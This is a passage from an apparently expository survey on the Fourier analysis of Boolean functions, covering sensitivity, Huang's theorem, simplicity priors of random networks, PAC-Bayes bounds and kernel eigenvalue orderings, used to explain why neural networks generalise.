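N is at most about n^d, and an error of ε requires d to be on the order of AS(f)/ε. O'Donnell therefore states that functions with average sensitivity at most t can be learned from random examples in time n^(O(t/ε)). For fixed t and ε, this is polynomial in n, whereas learning an arbitrary function takes about 2^n steps.

Zhao (2026) gives two warnings about such results in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Fourier weight depends on the distribution of the inputs, so a function that is low-degree for uniformly random strings may not be low-degree under another distribution. The existence of a good low-degree polynomial also does not show that training a network will find it.

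### How weak the guarantee is

For n = 40, average sensitivity 4 and a tail of 0.25, the degree is 16. There are N = 1.5 × 10^11 sets of at most 16 bits, about 13% of all sets. To bring the error bound below 0.5, which is chance level for a balanced target, the algorithm needs N/m < 0.25. This requires m to be about 6 × 10^11 examples, more than half the number of different strings (1.1 × 10^12).

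Networks do far better than the low-degree algorithm on some targets of this kind. The parity of 4 bits has average sensitivity 4, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned the parity of 4 bits of a 40-bit input from 2,500 examples. The low-degree algorithm has to estimate 102,091 coefficients for this target, even when the degree is known to be 4.

One might hope that better mathematics would close the gap. The best-known proposal is the Fourier entropy-influence conjecture of Friedgut and Kalai (1996). Since the squared coefficients of a Boolean function add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy,

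H = Σ f̂(S)² · log₂(1/f̂(S)²).

The conjecture states that H ≤ C · AS(f), where the constant C is the same for every function. Low entropy would mean that a few coefficients describe most of the function. Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) explain in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* that coefficients whose squares are below 2^(−H/ε) have total weight of at most ε, and that at most 2^(H/ε) coefficients are larger. The number of coefficients that matter would then not depend on n. The conjecture is still open in general, but researchers have proved it for several classes, including symmetric functions and, in a recent preprint by Shmalo, all linear threshold functions.

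The conjecture would not help in the example, however. Paraashar and Saurabh report that C must exceed 6.45, so with average sensitivity 4 and ε = 0.25, the conjecture would allow at least 2^103 large coefficients, but a function on 40 bits has only 2^40 coefficients in total.

No method can learn every target with average sensitivity 4 from thousands of examples. Consider a function that outputs 0 unless its first two bits are both 1, in which case it uses the next 28 bits to look up its output in a table of 2^28 random bits. Those 28 bits contribute an average of 14 to the sensitivity on the quarter of inputs that use the table, or 3.5 over all inputs. The first two bits contribute 0.25 each, so the average sensitivity is 4. After a million examples, a learner has seen about 0.1% of the table. It can only guess the rest, so it is wrong on about 12.5% of all inputs, no better than always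 answering 0. The parity of 4 bits has the same average sensitivity, but a learner that considers only such parities can identify it from 21 examples. Average sensitivity alone therefore does not determine how many examples a target requires.

Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, reaches a similar conclusion for monotone functions. Monotonicity makes learning easier because the influence of a bit is then simply the difference between the average output with that bit at 1 and at 0. A learner can estimate it from random examples and ignore bits that score low. Parity defeats this approach, since each bit on its own is uncorrelated with the output. Biau studies monotone functions with values between 0 and 1, noisy labels and total influence of at most K. With m examples, the average squared error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between

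c · K²/(ln m)^(3/2) and C · K/√(ln m),

where c and C are constants. The upper bound barely depends on the number of bits, which can be almost exponential in m. But halving it requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, from 1,000 to 10^12. By the lower bound, no method could improve on this by more than a factor on the order of ln m for fixed K. The hard cases in Biau's lower bound take intermediate values, so it does not directly apply to Boolean targets, but the lookup table above shows that they can be hard too.

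### Maximum sensitivity gives stronger guarantees

A bound on the sensitivity at every input is a much stronger condition than a bound on the average. If f has maximum sensitivity s, its values on a Hamming ball of radius 2s determine f everywhere. Bhattamishra and colleagues credit this fact to a 2016 paper by Gopalan, Nisan and others.

The proof starts with a string x at distance r > 2s from the centre of the ball. This string has r neighbours one step closer to the centre, and at most s of them have a different output from x. Since r > 2s, more than half of these neighbours have the same output as x. We can therefore fill in f(x) by majority vote, first for strings at distance 2s + 1, then at 2s + 2, and so on.

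It follows that the number of functions with maximum sensitivity of at most s is at most 2^B, where B is the number of strings in the ball. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this in Appendix D of their paper to derive a generalisation bound. B also limits the VC dimension of this class of functions, which is the largest number of strings that the class can label in every possible way. B is at most on the order of n^(2s), and a standard theorem then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

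true error ≤ training error + √((c · n^(2s) · log(2em/(c · n^(2s))) + 8 log(4/δ))/m),

where m is the number of examples and c is a constant. This holds for every function in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner chose one. The memorising function h from above is no counterexample, because it has sensitivity 40 at most of its exceptions.

The bound is still loose. For n = 40 and s = 4, n^(2s) is 6.6 × 10^12, more than the number of strings. Counting the strings in the ball exactly gives B ≈ 10^8, and the formula for finite sets of functions then requires about 700 million examples for an error of 0.1. The bound also assumes that the trained network computes a function with low maximum sensitivity, which random sampling cannot establish.

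### Huang's theorem

The degree of a function is also at most the square of its maximum sensitivity, as Huang proved in 2019. Nisan and Szegedy had asked in the early 1990s whether some fixed power of the maximum sensitivity bounds the degree.

The proof first reduces the problem to a function f on n bits with degree n. If the degree is lower, we pick a largest set with a non-zero coefficient and fix all the bits outside it, which cannot raise the sensitivity. We then must find an input where f has sensitivity at least √n.

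Let g be the product of f and the parity of all n bits. The average of g is f's coefficient on the full set, which is not zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of the strings. Let A be the set of those strings. Neighbours have different parities, so f has different outputs on a string in A and its neighbour exactly when the neighbour is also in A. The sensitivity of f at a string in A is therefore its number of neighbours in A.

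The remaining step is to prove that any set of more than half of the cube's strings contains a string with at least √n neighbours in the set. Huang gives each edge of the cube a sign, +1 or −1, so that every square has an odd number of minus signs. Let M be the matrix with a row and a column for each string, where the entry for two neighbours is the sign of their edge and every other entry is 0. In M², the two routes between opposite corners of a square cancel, and each string's n routes to a neighbour and back contribute 1 each. M² is therefore n times the identity matrix, so the eigenvalues of M are √n and −√n, which occur equally often because the diagonal of M is zero.

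The eigenvectors of M with eigenvalue √n form a space of dimension 2^(n−1). The vectors that are zero outside A form a space of dimension greater than 2^(n−1). These dimensions add up to more than 2^n, the dimension of the whole space, so the two spaces share a non-zero vector v. Let x be the string where v has its largest absolute value. Multiplying v by M replaces the entry at x with a signed sum of the entries at its neighbours, and this sum must equal √n times the entry at x. Only neighbours in A contribute to the sum, and none contributes more than the entry at x in absolute value, so x has at least √n neighbours in A.

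The bound is tight. An AND of three ORs, each of three different bits, has degree 9 and maximum sensitivity 3.

A function with maximum sensitivity 4 has all its Fourier weight on sets of at most 16 bits, while average sensitivity 4 guarantees this for only three quarters of the weight. Low maximum sensitivity also makes a function an exact junta, meaning that it depends on a bounded number of bits, however long the input is. O'Donnell shows that in a function of degree k, every bit with any influence has influence of at least 2^(1−k). If the maximum sensitivity is s, then k is at most s² and the influences add up to at most s, so the function depends on at most s · 2^(s²−1) bits. For s = 2, that is 16 bits.

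The average and maximum do not fully describe how a function's sensitivity varies across inputs. Gopalan, Servedio and colleagues (2016), in *Degree and Sensitivity*, compare the sensitivity at a random input with the size of a random set S of input bits, drawn with probability f̂(S)². The two have the same mean, which is the average sensitivity, and the same mean square. For 3-bit majority, the mean square is 3 in both cases, but the mean cube is 6 for sensitivity and 7.5 for set size.

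The mean squared sensitivity gives a better tail bound than the mean. The weight above degree d is at most the mean squared sensitivity divided by d². If a function has sensitivity 4 at every input, the weight above degree 16 is at most 16/256, or 6%, whereas the bound from the mean is 25%. Gopalan and colleagues conjecture that the mean of each higher power of the set size is also bounded by the mean of the same power of the sensitivity, up to constants that do not depend on n. If so, low sensitivity at most inputs would be enough for strong concentration.

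### Low sensitivity and short descriptions

Bhattamishra and colleagues write that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the function's full table of outputs. They add that the converse can fail. Parity, for example, has the highest possible sensitivity, but a very short program can print its table.

Low maximum sensitivity does imply simplicity. If a function has maximum sensitivity s, a program can store its values on a ball of radius 2s and fill in the rest by majority vote. For n = 40 input bits and s = 4, this takes about 10^8 bits, compared with 10^12 for the full truth table.

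Low average sensitivity does not imply simplicity. A function that outputs 1 on a random 1/n of all n-bit strings and 0 elsewhere has an average sensitivity of about 2, by the formula 2np(1−p) for biased random functions with p = 1/n. For n = 40, the average sensitivity is about 1.95, and there are about 2^(1.9 × 10^11) ways to choose the strings. Fewer than 2^b programs are shorter than b bits, so almost all of these functions need a program of about 1.9 × 10^11 bits, a sixth of the length of the full truth table. As n grows, the required length increases almost as fast as 2^n, while the average sensitivity never exceeds 2.

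A weaker claim holds if we allow small errors. The constant 0 agrees with this function on 97.5% of inputs and has a very short program. More generally, Friedgut's theorem lets us describe any function up to an error of ε by naming the bits that a junta depends on and listing its outputs. Naming a bit takes about log₂ n bits, so for fixed average sensitivity and fixed ε, the length of the description grows only logarithmically with n.

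A low-sensitivity function can still need a long description at a given n. For most of the 28-bit lookup tables above, even a description that is allowed to be wrong on 5% of all inputs needs about 75 million bits. That is much shorter than a full table of 10^12 outputs, but far more information than a few thousand labels provide.

### Whether real targets qualify

The remaining step is to show that real targets have low average sensitivity. No theorem can establish this, since nearly all Boolean functions have an average sensitivity close to n/2, so the evidence has to come from measurements on real tasks. But all the results above about average sensitivity assume that every string is equally likely, which is not true of images or sentences.

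The assumption matters even for independent bits. Suppose each of 100 bits is 1 with probability 0.01. Their OR is 0 with probability 0.37. Its total influence, measured by redrawing one bit at a time, is about 0.73, and stays near that value with 1,000 bits that are each 1 with probability 0.001. Yet knowing any ten of the 100 bits gives no better prediction than always answering 1.

Friedgut's junta theorem therefore fails for strongly biased bits. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* gives a replacement, which Filmus and Minzer obtained by prompting ChatGPT 6 and then simplifying its proof. If the total influence is at most K, the function is within ε of a decision list. A decision list is a sequence of rules that each check whether certain bits are all 1 and, if so, fix the output. Here each rule checks at most 2^(O(K/ε)) bits. So low influence still implies a kind of simplicity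 in this setting, although the list as a whole can involve all the bits.

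## The view that networks favour low-sensitivity functions before any training

A network with random weights usually computes a Boolean function with far lower average sensitivity than a function picked at random. On one account of generalisation, trained networks favour low sensitivity because training only rules out the functions that contradict the data and leaves this initial preference in place among the rest.

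Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed this account in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had 7 input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To estimate the prior P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, they drew the weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r · ln 2^128), which is 1.1% for the most common one. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, no function would be likely to appear twice.

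The common functions had output tables that compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean formula and with two measures of how its output responds to changes in the input, so the experiment cannot single out sensitivity as the property that matters.

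Parity helps to separate a bias towards low sensitivity from a bias towards short descriptions, because it has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019) conclude that wide random networks compute parity with a probability exponentially small in n. A short description is therefore not enough to make a function common among these networks.

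### From the prior to a guarantee

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data. The likelihood P(S|f) is the probability of the training labels S if f is the target. Without noise in the labels, it is 1 if f is right on all m training strings and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then

P(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Functions that get any example wrong drop to zero, and the others keep their relative odds. We could sample from the posterior by drawing random weights again and again until a network makes no training errors.

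How well such a network generalises depends on P(S). Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad function fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), so the expected total prior probability of the bad functions that fit is also at most e^(−εm). By Markov's inequality, their actual total is at most e^(−εm)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by P(S) then bounds the posterior probability of drawing a bad function by e^(−εm)/(δ · P(S)), which is small once εm is well above ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ).

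The counting argument for a finite set F of functions used ln|F| in place of ln(1/P(S)). It failed for low average sensitivity because too many functions qualify, but a prior can assign them different probabilities. The probabilities of the 28-bit lookup tables sum to at most 1, so almost all of these tables must be extremely improbable, while a dictator can be much more probable.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a sharper version, the PAC-Bayes theorem. With probability at least 1−δ over the training set, the expected error ε of a function drawn from the posterior satisfies

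−ln(1−ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m−1).

If all functions are equally likely, P(S) is 2^(−m) and the theorem's upper bound on the error is above 1/2. With real networks and data, the bound can be informative. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. For handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), they were 48.5% and 32.0%. The MNIST bound corresponds to a P(S) of roughly e^(−1,400), compared with e^(−6,900) if all functions were equally likely.

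### The average sensitivity of a wide random network

For wide networks, we can calculate the expected average sensitivity under the prior. Let each bit be −1 or +1, and let φ(x) be the last layer's output before the threshold at zero. Each neuron sums many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of φ(x) and φ(y) for any two strings x and y approaches a Gaussian with mean zero as the hidden layers get wider. This is called the Gaussian-process limit. All the strings have the same length as vectors, so φ has the same variance at each of them. The correlation between φ(x) and φ(y) depends only on the overlap t = 1 − 2h/n, where h is the number of bits in which x and y differ. De Palma and colleagues write this correlation as F(t), with F(1) = 1.

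We now need the probability that two such Gaussians have opposite signs. We can generate a pair with correlation ρ by drawing a random vector in the plane, with all directions equally likely, and projecting it onto two unit vectors separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The projections have opposite signs when the random vector falls in one of two wedges, each with angle arccos(ρ). This happens with probability 2 · arccos(ρ)/(2π) = arccos(ρ)/π.

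Flipping one bit gives an overlap of 1 − 2/n. If F has slope F′(1) at t = 1, the correlation is about 1 − 2F′(1)/n for large n. Since arccos(1−s) is about √(2s) for small s, the output changes with probability of about (2/π) · √(F′(1)/n). This holds for every string and every bit, so we multiply by n to get

expected AS(f) ≈ (2/π) · √(F′(1) · n) ≈ 0.64 · √(F′(1) · n).

A single neuron without a threshold term has F(t) = t, so its expected average sensitivity is 0.64√n, about 80% of the value for majority. On 10,000 bits, this is 64, compared with 5,000 for a random function. For a single neuron with Gaussian weights, the result does not depend on the central limit theorem. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) prove in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* that two strings differing in a fraction v of their bits get different outputs with probability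 exactly (2/π) · arctan √(v/(1−v)).

### Depth, weight variance and activation function

For ReLU networks without threshold terms, F′(1) is 1 at every depth, which follows from a recursion that De Palma and colleagues derive. Depth therefore affects the expected average sensitivity only through smaller corrections. For 40-bit inputs, the recursion gives an expected average sensitivity of 4.0 with no hidden layer, 3.8 with two and 3.0 with ten. The variance of the weights has no effect, because scaling all the weights only rescales φ.

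Random thresholds lower the constant because each one adds the same random number to its neuron's sum for every input. If the thresholds have variance 1 and the weights have variance 1 divided by the width of the layer below, every layer halves F′(1), so each extra layer divides the average sensitivity by √2. Increasing the weight variance relative to the threshold variance moves F′(1) back towards 1.

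The weight variance matters more for tanh neurons, which squash their sum into the range from −1 to 1. With small weights, differences between two inputs shrink from layer to layer, and with large weights they grow. Physicists call these the ordered and chaotic regimes. In the chaotic regime, F′(1) can grow exponentially with depth. The average sensitivity of a network of fixed depth is still of order √n when n is far larger than F′(1), but for smaller n it can be close to n/2.

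If hidden neurons output only the sign of their sum, F′(1) is infinite and the √n law fails. According to Jonasson and colleagues' formula, flipping one of 10,000 input bits changes about 0.6% of the neurons in the first hidden layer, 5% in the second and 14% in the third, and the share approaches 50% in deeper layers. The average sensitivity grows as n^(3/4) with one hidden layer and as n^(7/8) with two. Jonasson and colleagues prove that if the depth increases with n, a little input noise makes the output almost uncorrelated with its original value. If the depth stays bounded, the network is noise stable. Random networks therefore have low sensitivity only with particular architectures and initial weights.

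### Distance to the nearest string with the other output

Sensitivity varies widely between strings around its average of 0.64√n. De Palma and colleagues proved that the nearest string with a different output is on average about √(n/(2π · F′(1) · ln n)) bit flips from a given string. This is at least 13 flips for ReLU networks on 10,000 bits, whereas for a random function the distance is almost always one flip.

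The proof counts the strings at distance h from x. For h near √n, the logarithm of their number is about (h/2) · ln n. If φ(x) is z standard deviations from zero, each of these strings has the opposite output from x with probability about exp(−nz²/(8F′(1) · h)). The expected number of strings with the opposite output therefore rises from almost zero to very large at the distance where the two exponents cancel, h = z/(2√F′(1)) · √(n/ln n). The average of |z| is √(2/π), which gives the result. In simulations of networks with two hidden ReLU layers, the constant in front of √(n/ln n) was 0.405, compared with a predicted 0.399.

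Most inputs to an untrained network have sensitivity 0. In an exhaustive search with 100 bits, De Palma and colleagues found that only 38% of random strings had any neighbour with a different output. The Gaussian-process formula gives an average sensitivity of about 6 for these networks, so the strings with nonzero sensitivity must average about 16. The majority function also has sensitivity 0 on most inputs and high sensitivity on the rest.

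A second theorem shows that when bits are flipped in random order, the average number of flips before the output first changes is at least a constant times n. A heuristic argument gives at least n/4 for ReLU networks, and simulations gave about n/3. For a random function, the average is 2. The theorem is consistent with the √n law because the output changes come in clusters, since φ can cross zero many times once it is close to it. On 10,000 bits, a flip changes a random network's output with probability 0.0064. If changes were independent, the first would come after about 160 flips on average, but because they cluster, it comes after about 3,300.

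De Palma and colleagues also checked whether these distances changed with training. They trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. On random strings of pixels, the trained networks' average distance was still close to the 4.33 flips that the formula predicts. On test images, the average was 10.5 flips for correctly classified images and 2.3 for misclassified ones.

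However, their claim that all functions with such large distances have low Kolmogorov complexity is too strong. Random functions that output 1 on very few strings are counterexamples. Most strings are far from any string where such a function outputs 1, but the shortest program for the function can still be exponentially long.

### The problem of unbalanced outputs

Random networks often give the same output on most strings, and this imbalance alone lowers average sensitivity. A random function that outputs 1 on a share p of strings has an average sensitivity of about 2p(1−p)n. The low values could therefore reflect only a preference for nearly constant functions.

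In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that this imbalance exists for a single neuron with no threshold term, inputs of 0 and 1, and weights equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of n-bit strings on which the neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, because once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the 2^n ways of choosing their signs gives a different number. On 7 bits, the neuron therefore computes the constant 0 with probability 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 for a function chosen uniformly at random. They also proved that adding ReLU layers makes the functions computed by wide networks more unbalanced on average, at least when there are no threshold terms. In their experiments, very deep networks computed one of the two constant functions almost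 all the time.

But imbalance explains only a small part of the low sensitivity. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, as it is for the single neuron, the average of 2p(1−p) is 1/3. Random functions with this distribution of p would have an average sensitivity of n/3 instead of n/2. The neuron's average sensitivity is at most 0.8√n.

We can control for imbalance by dividing the average sensitivity by the function's variance, 4p(1−p). This ratio is at least 1 for any non-constant function, by the Poincaré inequality, and about n/2 for random functions, whatever the value of p. The expected variance under the prior is twice the probability that two random strings get different outputs. Two random strings have an overlap close to 0, so the expected variance is about (2/π) · arccos(F(0)). The table gives the values for 40 bits, with inputs of −1 and +1 and no threshold terms. The last column is the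 expected average sensitivity divided by the expected variance.

| Source of the function | Average sensitivity | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Two hidden ReLU layers | 3.8 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| Ten hidden ReLU layers | 3.0 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| Coin tosses | 20 | 1 | 20 |

All three networks have a much lower ratio of average sensitivity to variance than the random function, and the gap widens with n. On 10,000 bits, their ratios are 64, 94 and 191, compared with 5,000 for the random function. However, deeper ReLU networks are more sensitive relative to their variance than shallower ones, and have a lower average sensitivity only because their outputs are more unbalanced.

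A network with tanh neurons, no threshold terms and inputs of −1 and +1 avoids the problem, because reversing every input bit reverses its output. Exactly half of all input strings therefore have output 1, whatever the weights. The √n law still holds for these networks at a fixed depth.

The preference for low sensitivity also appears among functions with the same balance. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues studied single neurons that take 7 input bits and output 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 possible strings. The seven most common functions were the seven dictators, which have the lowest average sensitivity possible for a balanced function.

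### Changing the prior and watching the error

A correlation between simplicity and prior probability does not show that the prior causes good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 7-bit study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the prior while keeping the architecture and training method the same. They used 10-layer tanh networks and raised the spread of the initial weights, σw, in steps from 1 to 8, which moves the networks into the chaotic regime.

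About 2^K functions have complexity K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. At one extreme, σw = 1, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K). This offset the growing number of functions, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity level. At the other extreme, σw = 8, the simplest functions were still around 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random networks almost always computed one of them.

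After training on 64 strings, the σw = 1 networks had much lower error on simple targets than the σw = 8 networks, but the advantage shrank as the target became more complex. The σw = 1 networks typically learned a function that was simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 networks typically learned one that was more complex.

Larger initial weights could also affect the result by changing how training proceeds. To test whether the prior was enough to explain the difference, Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without training any networks. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1−ε)^m. For each complexity K, they averaged this probability over the five functions of that complexity closest to the target, then multiplied the average by the prior probability of K. They compared this predicted posterior with the complexities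 of the functions found in 1,000 training runs. The two distributions were similar for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of σw. Using only the closest function, or the closest 50, made little difference.

This is good evidence that the prior matters, but the study measured complexity by compression, not average sensitivity. Raising σw increases both. With very large weights, tanh neurons behave like sign neurons, and by the formula of Jonasson and colleagues, a wide 10-layer network on 7 bits then has an average sensitivity of about 3.5, the same as a random function. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity directly in random transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

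### Whether training samples from the prior

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Nobody trains them by drawing random sets of weights until one fits the data, which would take about e^1,400 attempts for the MNIST labels above. SGD could favour quite different functions from those the prior favours.

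*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes how, in theory, gradient descent with the right amount of added noise draws weights from the posterior. It then ends up near each minimum of the error with a probability proportional to the posterior probability of the surrounding region. But ordinary training has different noise and usually stops early, so experiments are needed to test whether it also samples from the posterior.

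Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two distributions directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell odd from even digits, using the same 10,000 images but new random weights each time. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possibilities. They then drew a million functions from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases, and a function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for other training methods, for images of clothing and for an LSTM on film reviews.

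The figure of 10^30 makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Both learners labelled about 98% of the test images correctly, so they could differ only on the few difficult ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two learners that agree on how hard each of the 100 images is will therefore roughly agree on the probability of every function. The experiment shows that SGD and the prior favour similar functions on tasks that both learn well, but it provides little evidence about targets that are much harder for one of them to learn.

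Trained networks can learn sparse parities from fewer examples than Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network's prior would need. That prior is a Gaussian process, so the posterior average of the network's output φ is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, one for each training string, and the labels determine only the coefficients. These functions span at most m dimensions. The 91,390 parities of 4 out of 40 bits are orthogonal to each other, so on average at most a fraction m/91,390 of a parity's squared norm lies in that space. With 2,500 examples this is 2.7%, and the average output is almost unrelated to the target. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned such a parity from 2,500 examples.

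This limit does not apply to networks of finite width, because their hidden neurons can specialise in the relevant bits. It therefore counts against the Gaussian-process approximation, not against Bayesian sampling in general. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge the gap and use the prior only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect features learned during training to help explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

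## The view that gradient training learns the low-degree parts first

A second account attributes the preference to training itself. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and networks often learn parities of few bits long before parities of many bits. If training stops once the network fits its data, the network may never learn high-degree terms that the fit doesn't require. Since a Boolean function's average sensitivity is at most its degree, such a network also tends to have low sensitivity.

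### Why low degrees come first in very wide networks

The simplest case is a very wide network whose weights barely move during training, so its output changes like that of a linear model with fixed features. The kernel K(x, y) measures how much a correction at string y moves the output at string x. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, study these kernels for fully connected networks on the Hamming cube. With bits coded as −1 and +1, the kernel depends only on the overlap of x and y, as the correlation does in the Gaussian-process limit, so K(x, y) = Φ((x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n) for some function Φ.

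Applying the kernel to a function f means averaging K(x, y) · f(y) over all strings y. Let f be χ_S, the parity of the bits in S, and write zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ. As y runs through all strings, so does z. Since yᵢ = xᵢzᵢ, we have χ_S(y) = χ_S(x) · χ_S(z), and the result is

χ_S(x) · (the average over z of χ_S(z) · Φ((z₁ + … + zₙ)/n)).

The factor in brackets does not depend on x, so the kernel multiplies the parity by a constant. The parity is therefore an eigenfunction, and the constant is its eigenvalue. By symmetry, the eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits in S, so we can write it as μ_k when S has k bits.

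Suppose the network trains on all strings with squared error and learning rate η. Each step subtracts 2η times the kernel applied to the current error, which multiplies the error's coefficient on a k-bit parity by 1 − 2ημ_k. Parities with large eigenvalues μ_k therefore converge quickly. Raising the learning rate speeds up the others only to a limit, because training diverges once η exceeds 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

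For example, the kernel Φ(t) = e^t has eigenvalues proportional to tanh(1/n)^k, so on 40 bits each extra degree makes them about 40 times smaller. At the highest stable learning rate, cutting the error by a factor of e takes about 20 steps for a single bit and 1.3 million for a 4-bit parity.

### The order holds only within even and within odd degrees

Yang and Salman prove that μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …. If S is a set of k bits, and a and b are two bits outside it, then μ_k − μ_{k+2} is the average of χ_S(z) · (1 − z_a z_b) · Φ. The factor 1 − z_a z_b is 0 when the two bits agree. Half the time they differ, and then the factor is 2 and the bits cancel in the sum inside Φ. The difference is therefore the average of χ_S(z) · Φ over the other n−2 bits. For these networks Φ is a power series with no negative coefficients, and the average of a parity times a power of a sum of bits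 is never negative, so the difference cannot be negative.

This argument compares only degrees that are two apart. If a network has no threshold terms and its neurons use erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, every even-degree eigenvalue is zero. In the wide limit, such a network can learn the parity of three bits but not the parity of two. The ordering also allows ties. Yang and Salman found that all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal for a 32-layer erf network with large weights on 7 bits, which leaves no preference for low degree among the odd functions.

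Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, state the same result for transformers with linear attention. In attention, each position in a sequence combines information from the others, using weights that a softmax function makes positive. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. According to their Proposition 2.1, the kernel again depends only on the overlap, the parities are its eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalues do not increase with degree among the even degrees or among the odd degrees. (They write "do not decrease", but their inequalities are in the opposite direction.) They conclude that transformers have a weak bias towards low sensitivity.

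The proposition therefore does not rank a 2-bit parity above a 3-bit one. Whether its premise holds can also depend on how the bits are grouped into tokens. For one linear-attention layer with independent random weights and a linear readout from every token, a direct calculation gives a last-layer kernel proportional to the overlap of x and y times the sum of ⟨x_s, y_r⟩² over all pairs of tokens s and r. If each token is a single bit, the kernel depends only on the overlap. But with two four-bit tokens and x all +1, the kernel is twice as large when y has two −1s in one token as when it has one in each, although the overlap is the same.

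### A lower bound from noise stability

Kernels describe only networks whose features stay fixed. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, prove a limit that also covers networks that learn features. It uses noise stability. If y is a copy of a random string x with each bit flipped independently with probability δ, the noise stability of f is the average of f(x) · f(y). In Fourier terms,

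Stab_δ(f) = Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| · f̂(S)², over all sets S of bits,

so it is small when nearly all the weight is on large sets.

The theorem concerns a balanced target on n bits, padded with n irrelevant bits. A fully connected network with E connections starts from random weights that treat all bits alike. It trains for T steps of gradient descent with large batches, learning rate η, gradients limited to size A and added noise of size σ. For suitable δ below 1/4, half its mean squared error is at least

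1/2 − (ηT√E · A/σ) · Stab_δ(f)^(1/4).

Answering 0 on every input scores 1/2. For the parity of n bits and δ close to 1/4, the last factor is about 2^(−n/4). This is about 1/1,024 for 40 bits, which moderate training can overcome, but about 10^−30 for 400 bits. The padding matters because there is only one parity of all the bits, so without padding the initial weights could encode it.

High average sensitivity alone is not enough for the bound to apply. One example is the function that copies x₁ when x₂ is +1 and outputs the parity of all n bits otherwise. Its average sensitivity is (n+1)/2, slightly above a random function's, but half its Fourier weight is on sets of one or two bits. Its noise stability at δ = 1/4 is therefore more than 3/16 for any n, and the theorem does not rule out learning part of it.

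### Freezing one bit

The same paper tests the bias toward low degree by holding one bit constant during training. If bit k is always +1, a parity that contains it equals the same parity without it on every training input. A learner biased toward low degree uses the version without bit k, so it learns f with bit k fixed at +1.

At test time, bit k varies freely. The learned function is right whenever the bit is +1. When the bit is −1, it gives the target's output for the flipped string, so it is wrong exactly when flipping bit k changes the target's output. The error rate is therefore Infₖ(f)/2. Each wrong sign has a squared error of 4, so half the mean squared error is Infₖ(f). Freezing each bit in turn and adding up these losses gives the average sensitivity of the target.

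For majority on 3 bits, suppose the first bit is always 0 during training, which is +1 in the recoded form. The expansion reduces to ½ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₂x₃, the function that outputs 1 only when both other bits are 1. At test time this function is wrong on two of the eight strings, 101 and 110, so the error rate is 1/4. Half the mean squared error is 1/2, which equals the influence of the first bit.

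Abbe and colleagues trained networks on an 11-bit function whose first three bits select one of eight overlapping 3-bit windows in the rest of the string, and whose output is the majority within that window. Bit 6 is in three of the eight windows and decides the majority in each of them half the time, so its influence is 3/16, or 0.19. They froze bits 4 to 11 in turn and averaged 40 runs for each. For every bit, the losses of a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a transformer were close to that bit's influence. An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing across positions and mixing within them, followed the same pattern but with an offset. With bit 6 frozen, it used the constant term and the frozen bit about equally.

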